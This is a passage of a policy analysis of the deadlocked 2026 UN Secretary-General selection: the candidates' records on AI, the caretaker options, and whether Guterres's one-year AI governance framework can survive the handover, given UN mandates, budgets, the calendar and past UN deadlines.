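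In some rounds, the five permanent members vote on red ballots, so the count shows how many of them object to a candidate. The Council used coloured ballots in its sixth poll, then went back to identical ones for the seventh because Nusseibeh had just entered the race, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). It used red ballots again in the tenth, on 30 November. ABC News gives these results for the top four of the eight candidates:

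| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discourage votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica), head of UN Trade and Development | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates), minister of state and former UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana), UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina), head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 7 | 8 | 3 |

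These figures come from leaked, unofficial results that the campaign group 1 for 8 Billion published and the UN news site PassBlue also reported, according to Arete News' *Nusseibeh gains ground as U.N. leadership race remains deadlocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (2026) gives Rodrigues-Birkett seven discourage votes instead of five, so the leaks do not fully agree. Individual votes are secret, so the leaks show only that two permanent members oppose Grynspan, not which two or why.

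Grynspan already has more than the nine votes she needs, but two permanent members object to her. She can win without their support if they stop objecting. Guterres won this way in 2016, when one permanent member marked "no opinion" in the final poll. Nusseibeh needs one more vote and has one permanent member against her. Rodrigues-Birkett also needs one more vote but has two permanent members against her. Grossi needs two more votes and has three permanent members against him.

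Support for candidates can change quickly. Three permanent members opposed Nusseibeh on 20 November, but only one did ten days later. Grossi lost support, falling from nine encourage votes in the seventh poll to seven in the tenth. A forecast based on the tenth poll could be wrong within a week, especially since a deal among the permanent members might favour somebody who has never led the polls.

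### What the candidates have said and done on AI

The best-known public event of the campaign took place two months before Guterres proposed the framework, so it could not test anyone's view of it. Grynspan, Grossi and Rodrigues-Birkett took part in the event, a UN town hall on 23 July, with three other candidates, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. Nusseibeh entered the race on 21 October, so hers is the only one of the four campaigns that began after the proposal.

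#### Grynspan

Grynspan has the clearest record on AI of the four. In April 2025 UN Trade and Development, the agency she leads, devoted its Technology and Innovation Report to AI. The report projected that the global AI market would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033, and warned that AI could affect 40% of jobs. It also found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were absent from the major international discussions on AI governance.

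When the report came out, Grynspan called for stronger international cooperation to create a global AI framework. Her language was close to Guterres's, but her agency meant something different by it. The agency proposed a shared global facility to give poorer countries access to computing power, and a system in which companies would publicly disclose how their AI works and what effects it has. These proposals match the transparency and capacity items on Guterres's list but don't cover independent testing of frontier models or the risk of losing control of them.

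An agency head also speaks for an institution, and a trade and development agency would naturally view AI in terms of jobs and investment. Grynspan would have a wider remit as Secretary-General. Her record suggests that she would find it easy to defend the framework to developing countries and might emphasize safety less than Guterres did in the autumn.

Grynspan's home country, Costa Rica, co-led the 2025 talks on the UN's AI bodies and in 2023 hosted a regional conference that called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. As Secretary-General, she would not take instructions from Costa Rica, but she would know diplomats who had recently negotiated an AI text at the UN.

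#### Nusseibeh

Nusseibeh has led a UN negotiation on digital technology. In 2015 she and Latvia's ambassador co-facilitated the General Assembly's ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a pair of UN meetings on internet access and governance. In the main dispute, China and many developing countries wanted governments to have more say over the internet, while the United States and its allies wanted companies and civil society to keep sharing control with governments. The text that the Assembly adopted by consensus that December left the dispute mostly unresolved. It also renewed the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that cannot make rules, for ten years.

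That experience would help anyone trying to get 193 governments to agree on AI within a year. It also shows that governments agree much more readily to continue discussions than to name an overseer.

Nusseibeh was the Emirates' ambassador when the country sat on the Security Council in 2022 and 2023. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, her deputy asked for commonly agreed rules but warned against over-regulation. That December, her mission and Albania's held an informal Council meeting on AI and disinformation. These were her government's positions, which an ambassador has to present whether or not she agrees.

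The Emirates now has ties to both sides of the argument. It endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call, but it also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica and is spending heavily on data centres that run on American chips. A Secretary-General from the Emirates might have unusually good access to Washington on AI, but poorer countries could reasonably wonder whether she would press the companies her country depends on. She also faces opposition from human rights groups over accusations that the Emirates has backed the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war, which the Emirates denies.

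#### Grossi

Grossi runs the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate that Guterres and many others have suggested as a model for governing AI. His public work on AI has been more about electricity. He argues that data centres will need nuclear power, and in December 2025 the IAEA held its first international symposium on AI and nuclear energy.

The nuclear analogy has limits, which Grossi would know better than most. An inspector can weigh uranium, count fuel rods and take dust samples that show whether a plant has enriched material. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy to another country in minutes. Inspectors could more easily count the chips in a large data centre, but that would not show what a model can do. IAEA inspectors also rely on legal agreements with each government. The agency dates from 1957, but most countries accepted full inspections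 only after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Guterres's request would not create similar rights to examine AI models.

The agency's system for warning of nuclear accidents is less famous but fits the Bridgetown request better. Under a 1986 convention, governments must promptly report a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, and the IAEA passes on the warning. Governments negotiated the convention within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. Guterres wants more openness about serious AI incidents, and Washington has offered China a notification channel, so a Secretary-General who had run such a system could make a practical proposal. But Grossi is unlikely to get the chance because three permanent members oppose him.

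#### Rodrigues-Birkett

Rodrigues-Birkett's connection to the Bridgetown agenda is mainly regional. Her country, Guyana, belongs to the Caribbean Community along with Barbados, and neither country has a frontier AI developer or much power to bargain with one. Guyana sat on the Security Council in 2024 and 2025, and the Council held high-level debates on AI in both years.

A Secretary-General from a small Caribbean country would have good reasons to care about testing in local languages, shared computing and who pays for cross-border damage. She could ask Mottley, an obvious choice, to sponsor a draft resolution. But these are inferences from her nationality, which is not evidence of whether she would spend her first year on AI or whether she accepts Guterres's view that governments need independent oversight of advanced models.

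#### AI's place in the campaign

In June, four of the five candidates then in the race presented their visions to governments. CNA's *Candidates for UN's top job urge its renewal and bolstering human rights* (2026) focused on those two themes, against the background of a severe financial crisis. The Straits Times' November account of what the winner will inherit lists wars, cuts in American funding, the UN's declining relevance and pressure to make it leaner, but not AI.

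ABC News names AI, along with the wars in Iran and Ukraine, among the issues that divide the permanent members and make it hard for them to agree on a leader. This seems to describe their relations accurately, but it does not show that any of them has judged a candidate on AI. The wars are far more likely to decide a vote.

### Whether a candidate would avoid the subject

One can argue that whoever wins will have said as little as possible about a UN framework. Washington rejects global governance of AI and can veto any candidate. The countries that most want the framework are small, and most have no seat on the Security Council. They can question candidates in the public dialogues, but they vote only after the Council has settled on one name. A candidate who praises independent oversight therefore risks a veto while pleasing governments that can do little to help.

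This is probably right about the last weeks of the campaign, but past support for global rules does not necessarily disqualify a candidate. Grynspan called for a global AI framework in 2025, after the Trump administration had taken office, and she still leads. The United States may be one of the two permanent members opposing her, but AI would be only one possible reason for its opposition.

American officials have publicly stressed issues other than AI. A US envoy said the choice should rest on merit, not on regional rotation or gender (Massoud, 2026, *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit*). By custom, the next Secretary-General would probably come from Latin America or the Caribbean, so ignoring rotation would help Nusseibeh the most of the four leading candidates. In November the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told candidates without enough support to "step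 aside" (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*).

Among the other permanent members, China backs a UN role in AI, France has its Paris Call and Britain is promoting the Manchester Compact. None of the three is likely to veto a candidate for being quiet about AI, but a candidate who dismissed the subject entirely would annoy them all. The safest position is that humans must keep control of AI and that poorer countries need help. Nearly everyone accepts this, and a candidate could say it to all five permanent members without promising anything about testing or oversight.

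Once in office, a Secretary-General has more freedom. The term is normally five years, and a permanent member cannot end it early over a speech it dislikes. The United States could still withhold money or block a second term, as it blocked Boutros Boutros-Ghali's in 1996. A new Secretary-General might also feel bound by promises made privately to win American support, which the public would have no way of knowing about.

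### Whether AI would make a good first cause

A new Secretary-General needs an issue on which the UN can achieve something early. Early success is unlikely on the wars because permanent members of the Security Council are fighting in some of them or arming one side. AI has a ready audience because many leaders raised concerns about it in September. The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, would be a natural occasion for a first major initiative. Convening experts and governments is also much cheaper than a peacekeeping mission, which is important because the UN is short of money.

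AI would also let a new leader appeal to both rich and poor countries. Grynspan could plausibly present the framework mainly as a matter of development, Nusseibeh as a negotiation between blocs, and Grossi as a problem of verification.

The case against the next Secretary-General taking up the effort is that Guterres has already attached his name and a date to it. Many people will credit him if governments finish a text by 23 November 2027, but his successor will have to answer questions about the failure if they don't. A cautious successor would have good reason to drop the date and keep the parts that more governments support. A public quarrel with Washington at the start of the term would also be risky when the UN needs American money.

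The next Secretary-General will most likely support only part of Guterres's framework. They could promote common testing, incident reporting and help for poorer countries without endorsing a UN overseer, and might give the package another name. This would be a reasonable choice, since those items have the best chance of winning broad support. But it would omit the overseer, which Guterres included every time he described the framework, and it would remove much of the pressure on governments to finish within a year.

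A serious AI incident, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent that shut down hospitals in several countries, would make it hard for any Secretary-General to avoid the subject. It might also make Washington more willing to discuss common rules.

### Guterres's advice to his successor

In Bridgetown, Guterres promised to advise his successor that humanity must properly control AI to keep control of the world. That advice is about the importance of AI. In the reported remarks, he did not say he would ask the next Secretary-General to defend the one-year limit or independent oversight.

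In an interview before his last General Assembly, Guterres again warned governments about runaway AI and said he was "determined to fight" for the changes he believed in (Lederer, 2026, *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems*). He may therefore continue promoting the framework as a private citizen, which would keep it in the news but could irritate a successor who wanted to handle it differently.

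Guterres has kept quiet about the contest. In early December he declined to comment on the choice, except to say it was "absolutely essential" to have a Secretary-General chosen as quickly as possible. His restraint is sensible. Critics cited by The Straits Times say he has fallen out with both Washington and Moscow, so his endorsement could lose a candidate a vote. Given this restraint, he is also unlikely to have asked anyone to commit publicly to the framework.

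The late decision limits how much advice Guterres can give his successor. The Assembly appointed him on 13 October 2016, which gave him eleven weeks to prepare. If the Council chooses a successor in mid-December, that person will have about two weeks to choose a team, learn about the budget and talk to Guterres about everything from Ukraine to AI. A proposal with no draft resolution or sponsor could easily get little attention in those talks.

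### If nobody is in office on 1 January

The UN Charter contains no rule for a vacancy. According to *Come January, Will the UN Remain Virtually Headless?* (Deen, 2026), Waltz has said the Council will have to look at "caretaker-interim options" if it cannot reach a consensus. The General Assembly's president has refused to discuss hypothetical outcomes.

The Council has decided late before. It agreed on Kurt Waldheim on 21 December 1971, eleven days before his term began, and on Kofi Annan on 13 December 1996. So there is still time for an ordinary appointment, and Waltz said the goal was to settle the matter this year. But Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention research organisation, thinks a leadership vacuum is becoming more plausible by the day, according to ABC News.

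A group of governments could start negotiating the framework in January even if Guterres's post were vacant. But a vacancy would make it harder to set up a new overseer or testing programme, which would need both staff and money. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official quoted by The Straits Times, compared the organisation to a supertanker whose captain has died, where the first officer can do many things but cannot make senior appointments or settle the budget.

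#### Extending Guterres's term

Guterres has said he will not stay on as a caretaker, according to IANS's *UN may need contingency plan* (2026). A Russian official, Kirill Logvinov, named a temporary extension as one of the options under consideration. Extending Guterres's term by a few months would be the simplest solution on paper. It would also be best for the framework in the short run, because Guterres, its main advocate, would still have a staff and a platform.

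Governments have extended a Secretary-General's term before. In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie of Norway, the first Secretary-General, and the United States threatened to veto anyone else. The General Assembly bypassed the Security Council and voted 46 to 5 to keep Lie in office for three more years, arguing that the Council had recommended him for his first term and could not agree on a new recommendation. IANS considers it unlikely that the Assembly could do this today.

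The reasoning behind that vote would also apply only to someone the Council had already recommended. The Council has recommended Guterres, but not his deputy or the other officials diplomats mention. If he continues to refuse, the Assembly cannot simply repeat what it did in 1950.

The Soviet Union refused to recognise Lie after his term was extended, and he announced his resignation in 1952. This precedent gives little reason to hope that an extension would help an AI agreement. A Secretary-General whom one of the leading AI powers ignored could make speeches about common testing but would have little hope of bringing Washington and Beijing together on it.

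#### Appointing a caretaker

Diplomats have discussed giving the job temporarily to Guterres's deputy, Amina Mohammed, or to one of the under-secretaries-general, who run the UN's main departments. Mohammed has been deputy since 2017 and would need little time to learn the work. But under the 1997 resolution that created her post, a deputy's term cannot outlast the Secretary-General's, so governments would probably have to act to keep her in place.

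The precedent is U Thant of Burma, now Myanmar. After Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, the Council waited until November to recommend Thant as acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term, which ran to April 1963. According to IANS, press reports at the time attributed the temporary title to France, which disliked Thant's sympathy for Algerian independence. A year later the Council gave him a full term.

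Thant showed that an acting Secretary-General can do important work. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he wrote to John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev and proposed a pause in both arms shipments and the American naval blockade. Khrushchev accepted, and the exchange helped gain time for a settlement.

But Thant had a formal appointment, about 17 months to serve and the agreement of every permanent member. A caretaker who expected to leave within weeks would be in a much weaker position and would be very unlikely to confront the United States over AI. They would probably keep existing meetings on schedule, including preparations for the May Dialogue, and leave new requests to the next Secretary-General. A caretaker who wanted the permanent job would have even more reason to be cautious.

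If the Council followed the 1961 example, it would still have to agree on a caretaker, because the recommendation would need nine votes and no veto. Agreeing on a caretaker is easier because the appointment would not last five years. But once a caretaker is in office, the permanent members have less reason to choose a full-term Secretary-General quickly, and that delay is a danger for the framework.

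#### Looking for new candidates

Gowan thinks the standoff could also draw in last-minute candidates. A late entrant might appeal to all five permanent members because he or she had not had time to offend any of them.

New candidates would have one advantage for the AI framework, because they would normally have to submit vision statements and answer governments' questions after the Bridgetown call. Finland, Barbados or any other supporter could ask them directly whether they would promote the framework and whether they accepted the date. Most of the existing candidates made their best-known public appearances before there was anything specific to ask about.

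Nominations, hearings and more straw polls could easily take until the spring, and a Secretary-General who took office on 1 April would have less than eight months before Guterres's deadline. The Council could shorten the search by skipping most of the public stages, but governments would then lose the chance to question the candidates about AI.

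## Which parts of the AI agenda continue without Guterres

A new Secretary-General inherits every task that governments have set by resolution. These include the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and a review of the Global Digital Compact, so this work should continue in 2027 whoever is in office. Governments have not mandated the framework Guterres asked for in Bridgetown, his fund for poorer countries or his child safety pledge, so his successor could quietly drop them.

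### The work governments have mandated

The UN General Assembly established the Panel and the Dialogue in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The Panel publishes a yearly report and can also issue shorter briefs on particular topics whenever its members think them necessary. The members' three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), so they should serve until February 2029. The next Secretary-General will not have to recommend a new list of 40 experts until more than a year after the Bridgetown deadline.

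The Panel presented only a preliminary report in Geneva in July. Its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's co-chairs can also discuss their work with the whole General Assembly up to twice a year. If governments started writing a framework, a brief comparing how national institutes test frontier models would be very useful to them. The Panel's members could write such a brief without permission, as long as they didn't tell governments which method to choose.

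The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The President of the General Assembly appoints its co-chairs, so the meeting can go ahead even if the UN has no Secretary-General. On 16 October the President chose ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Saint Kitts and Nevis is a small Caribbean state like Barbados, and South Korea hosted an international AI summit in 2024. Both may be sympathetic to the Bridgetown agenda, although co-chairs have to work for all governments.

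The seven topics governments listed for the Dialogue include safe and trustworthy AI, compatibility between national approaches, and the transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. Most of Guterres's list fits under these topics. Independent evaluation of advanced models fits less easily, because "human oversight" most naturally means people supervising a machine, not outsiders supervising a company.

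Governments will also hold a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. They may decide there whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms, so the review is their main chance to strengthen or weaken the two bodies. The session lasts a year and resolution 79/325 sets no date for the review, so it could take place in 2028, after Guterres's deadline.

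### Whether the mandates allow a negotiation

None of these mandates authorises governments to negotiate a framework. The closest is the search for "common understandings" that Williams and Cha will lead. Only governments take part in those consultations, so they are more like a negotiation than the Dialogue is. But the result only feeds into the Compact review and "further discussions", and the resolution does not provide for a text that governments would adopt.

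If the wording is read generously, the co-chairs could pick frontier AI safety as a priority area and seek agreement on the outline of a framework, such as which models to test, for which dangers, and how to report the results. No government would need to sponsor a new resolution. If the wording is read strictly, they could only name safety as a priority and would have to leave the rest to the review. A government that opposed the framework would insist on the strict reading, which the wording supports at least as well as the generous one.

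The first Dialogue left them fairly little to build on. Its co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September with four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these include the promise of AI for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. Hardly any government would dispute either point, and agreeing on them is still far from agreeing on a list of tests that a model has to pass.

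*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the second Dialogue will have to go further. It describes the months before May as decisive and warns that the universal membership that makes the process legitimate also pulls it towards the lowest common denominator. Before the first meeting, two of the centre's researchers had already called for an "action-orientated" process in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). Their advice may persuade the co-chairs, but it gives them no extra authority.

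Delegations from 163 countries went to Geneva, which is good evidence that the UN can bring governments together on AI, and resolution 79/325 shows that it may do so again. But neither shows that those governments want common safety rules. The best recent test of what they will vote for came the day after Guterres spoke in Bridgetown, and it went badly for anyone hoping for consensus.

### The AI resolution now before the General Assembly

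The only draft resolution on AI governance known to be before the General Assembly's current session comes from Russia, and it does not take up Guterres's framework. The Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic matters, approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

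Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-paragraph Russian resolution, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It supports the Panel and the Dialogue and leaves out military AI. It also affirms the UN's central coordinating role and stresses technology transfer and digital sovereignty, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Neither article describes a provision that would create common tests, an overseer or a negotiation.

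Many of the objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. Britain said the need for a vote showed there was no consensus.

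Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, acknowledged that critics had accused his delegation of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Dialogue's summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia had removed the most problematic passages. He also said some opponents didn't want to prioritize helping developing countries or express concern that a few companies and states hold the technology. That may be true of some opponents, but it doesn't explain Norway's vote against, since Norway had launched an appeal in September for trusted AI expertise in every region.

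Russia's sponsorship surely mattered too, because European governments have little wish to give Russia a diplomatic success while it is at war in Ukraine. A similar text from Barbados or Finland would probably have lost fewer votes.

Still, opening a new negotiating track for the framework could draw the same complaint, even from governments that share its aims. The 57 opponents included many of the governments most worried about frontier AI, and they were defending the process they agreed on in 2025. A sponsor could reduce the risk by asking Williams and Cha to lead the talks and by presenting the framework as a result of the Dialogue. Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked governments to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, which suggests that supporters of a stronger UN role also care about protecting the existing process.

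### What rests on Guterres's own word

Guterres's successor can repeat the Bridgetown request, reword it or drop it. The same is true of the AI Child Safety Pledge and the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, the name Guterres gave in June to his request that companies disclose their environmental footprint.

The pledge has a better chance than most of surviving in another form. The Center on International Cooperation highlights child protection as a recurring theme of the first Dialogue. The co-chairs of the second could make it a priority area under their existing mandate, and few governments would want to be seen opposing it. But governments would then be discussing child safety in general, while only companies can promise to test a chatbot before children use it. Companies may feel less bound by that promise once Guterres, who asked for it, has left office.

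The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building has a partial mandate. According to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, governments asked the Secretary-General in the Global Digital Compact to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for helping poorer countries with AI, and to take into account his expert body's recommendation of a global fund. Because the financing would be voluntary, no government promised to pay.

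Guterres delivered a United Nations report on ways to finance AI capacity building in 2025. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes several. Development banks could share project costs with the fund. "AI development bonds" would raise money from investors immediately and repay them later from donors' pledges, so the fund would not have to wait years to start. A creditor could forgive a country's debt on condition that the country spent the savings on AI capacity. The report also favours grants that pay out only when a recipient reaches an agreed result, such as a certain number of trained specialists.

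All of these depend on somebody agreeing to pay. Bonds backed by pledges are worthless without the pledges, and forgiving a debt that would have been repaid costs the creditor as much as a grant.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres said of the fund, "Our target is 3 billion US dollars," according to the United Nations text of the speech. He added that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. He said he was "encouraged by the General Assembly", though it had only requested options for the fund. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported that he wanted the fund to help pay for skills, data and affordable computing power.

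The sum is about 0.6% of the half trillion dollars that, by Guterres's estimate, private investors put into AI infrastructure in 2025. If the fund reached its target and split the money equally among the 118 countries that UN Trade and Development found absent from the main AI governance discussions, each would get about $25 million. That could pay for a serious national testing team for a few years, but not for much computing power as well.

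In July, Guterres said he would "shortly submit" recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly. In Bridgetown the fund was still a proposal, according to allAfrica, and there are no widely reported pledges. If he submits the recommendations before he leaves, any government can act on them later, even if his successor has no interest in them.

The network of AI training and research centres is in a stronger position, although it too began with an invitation from Guterres. More than 20 governments had nominated centres by July. The centres belong to national institutions and can keep working together after he leaves if their governments continue to fund them.

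### Money and staff

In resolution 79/325, governments told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources". Officials who already have other jobs do much of the work. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, run the Dialogue's secretariat with the UN's technology office, ODET. Both agencies have their own budgets and elect their own leaders, so some of the Dialogue's staff do not depend on who succeeds Guterres. But the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, which will cost the agency about 8% of its budget.

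For anything beyond basic support, governments encouraged voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, and required donors' gifts to be made public. Disclosure is a sensible safeguard because AI companies are likely donors, but relying on voluntary funding makes participation uncertain. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Governments that can't afford to send an expert to a two-day meeting will struggle even more to take part in months of negotiations.

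The UN as a whole has little money to spare. The United States, its largest contributor, is responsible for 22% of the regular budget, and the Trump administration's funding cuts have hit the organisation hard, ABC News reported. In January 2026 Guterres warned governments of an "imminent financial collapse" because so many had not paid their dues. When payments are late, the Secretariat has to slow its spending and leave posts vacant, including posts in the approved budget.

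Guterres started a savings programme, UN80, in March 2025. For 2026, governments approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion and abolished some 2,900 posts. UN80 also includes a review of the thousands of tasks that governments have given the UN over the decades, to merge those that overlap. The AI mandates are too recent to be obvious targets, but finance ministries can easily use the review to argue against any new AI body, especially since ITU, UNESCO and ODET already work on AI.

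ODET is permanent but far too small to run a common testing programme. Britain alone spends tens of millions of pounds a year on its AI Security Institute, mostly to pay specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. If governments adopt a framework, the UN will have to leave the technical work to national institutes or find donors to fund it.

The Assembly usually settles the next year's budget in the last days of December, so it will probably set ODET's 2027 funding before a new Secretary-General has any say. That budget probably won't include money for a framework that governments haven't agreed to, though they can still add money during the year.

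The office's leadership is less certain. Guterres chose Amandeep Singh Gill, who has led the UN's work on technology since 2022, and the next Secretary-General can keep or replace him. Gill knows the negotiators and the proposal. If he were replaced in the spring, a newcomer would have to prepare the May Dialogue within weeks. If there is no Secretary-General in January, Gill may stay on for a while. That would help continuity, but he would have less authority to make promises to governments.

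### The calendar to November 2027

The one-year period that Guterres set runs from 23 November 2026 to 23 November 2027. Only the first 38 days fall within his term.

The negotiations on resolution 79/325 give a rough idea of how much time a framework would need. Governments decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue on 22 September 2024 and agreed on the terms 338 days later. At that pace, governments would have to agree to negotiate a framework by 20 December 2026, before Guterres leaves office, to finish by the deadline. In early December, there was no known sponsor.

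They could go faster, since some of those 338 days passed before the talks properly began. The first draft came out in March 2025, and the Assembly adopted the final version about five months later, in late August. At that pace, a framework's first draft would have to be ready by 23 June 2027. Whoever led the talks would need perhaps twelve weeks before that to consult governments and write it, so the Assembly would have to pass a resolution opening negotiations by the end of March. That resolution would have to be negotiated too, and two months for this is tight but realistic. A sponsor would therefore have to come forward by the end of January.

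| Date | Day | Event or latest workable date |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2026 | 0 | The Bridgetown call |
| December 2026 | 8–38 | The General Assembly considers the Russian draft |
| 31 December 2026 | 38 | Guterres's last day in office |
| 31 January 2027 | 69 | Latest date for a sponsor (estimate) |
| 31 March 2027 | 128 | Latest date for a resolution opening talks (estimate) |
| 3–4 May 2027 | 161–162 | Second Global Dialogue, informed by the Panel's next report |
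| 23 June 2027 | 212 | Latest date for a first draft (estimate) |
| September 2027 | About 290 | The Assembly's 82nd session opens, with the Compact review on its agenda |
| 23 November 2027 | 365 | Guterres's deadline |

On this schedule, governments would have 237 days to finish the talks after deciding to start them, about 70% of the time they spent negotiating the Panel and the Dialogue. Those were easier subjects because neither body can make rules. The estimates also depend on nobody deliberately slowing the talks.

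A sponsor could save time by using the May Dialogue. Williams and Cha have to consult governments about priorities anyway, and could gather views on a framework in the same meetings. If governments agreed on an outline in May, a first draft could follow within a few weeks. The Assembly would still have to authorise the negotiation, but it could do so in May or June, once diplomats had seen roughly what they were being asked to accept. A sponsor taking this route could wait until about mid-March.

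Autumn is the worst time of year for the talks. The General Assembly gets a new President every September, so responsibility for them would pass to someone new about eleven weeks before the deadline. Leaders then arrive for the annual debate, and from October the Assembly's committees handle most of their resolutions for the year. Officials in the larger economies may also be busy with Britain's Manchester Compact. Negotiators would be wise to settle nearly everything by the end of July.

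Governments could then postpone the hardest remaining parts, most likely independent oversight, by referring them to the Compact review, which may not take place until 2028. No one would have to vote against them. Supporters could guard against this by asking for an early review date or by writing 23 November 2027 into the resolution that opens the talks.

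## How earlier UN deadlines and handovers turned out

Governments at the UN have usually needed two to three years to negotiate an agreement of the kind Guterres asked for in Bridgetown. They have moved faster when the text was a short statement of principles or a resolution that only opened talks. Two days before Guterres set the one-year limit, a conference in Geneva ended without the treaty on autonomous weapons that he had wanted by 2026.

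### The cases and their dates

Six cases are most relevant to the Bridgetown call. In each, a Secretary-General asked for the agreement or promoted it in public, nearly all governments could take part in the decision, and UN documents give dates for the start and the result. Three also passed from one Secretary-General to the next, as the framework will.

| Case | Start | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
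| Treaty on autonomous weapons | 20 July 2023: Guterres asks for it by 2026 | 21 November 2026: no treaty, two more years of talks | 40, unfinished |
| Global Digital Compact | 10 September 2021: Guterres proposes it | 22 September 2024: adopted | 36 |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 22 September 2024: governments agree in principle | 26 August 2025: founding resolution; 6 July 2026: first Dialogue | 11 to the resolution, 21 to the Dialogue |
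| Migration compact | 19 September 2016: governments promise to negotiate it | 10 December 2018: adopted | 27 |
| Responsibility to protect | 21 March 2005: Kofi Annan asks leaders to endorse it | 16 September 2005: endorsed | 6 |
| Convention on terrorism | 21 March 2005: Annan asks for it by September 2006 | Not adopted by December 2026 | 260, unfinished |

The totals depend on the starting point. The migration compact took 27 months from governments' promise to negotiate it, but 32 from the report in which Ban Ki-moon, Guterres's predecessor, proposed it. Six hand-picked cases are far too few for a precise forecast. They probably make the UN look faster than it is, because a proposal that no government takes up leaves few documents that could be used to date it.

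### The 2026 deadline for autonomous weapons

Guterres first set this deadline in his July 2023 policy brief (Human Rights Watch, 2023). He wrote that governments should "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" (quoted by Stop Killer Robots). He and the president of the Red Cross repeated the date that October.

ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* also describes what the treaty should contain. Governments should ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, including any controlled by a machine-learning algorithm. For other autonomous weapons, they should limit the targets, the scale of force, and where and for how long an army may use them. Governments therefore had an outline of the treaty from the start, which they lack for the AI framework.

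Governments also set 2026 as an end date, but for a smaller task. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2023 its parties told a group of experts to work until 2026 on "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. These elements were possible parts of an agreement, and nobody had promised to turn them into one.

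Guterres chose a sensible date, aiming for the next occasion when governments would have to make a decision. The parties to the CCW hold a review conference every five years, and one was due in 2026. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the previous conference, in 2021, ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding measures. The AI framework has no such meeting in November 2027.

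The General Assembly never adopted his deadline. In its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* of 1 December 2025, the Assembly noted his calls to start negotiating a treaty but left out the date. It asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By then, 13 months remained of the three and a half years he had allowed.

The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the two organisations renewed their appeal in August 2026. When the review conference opened on 16 November, Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a treaty, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). He had originally wanted them to have finished one by then. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)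 describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, but in his 2023 texts he clearly asked governments to conclude them by that year.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference launch negotiations. About 100 governments supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words. When they finished after four in the morning, they had pledged to develop rules within two years but had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

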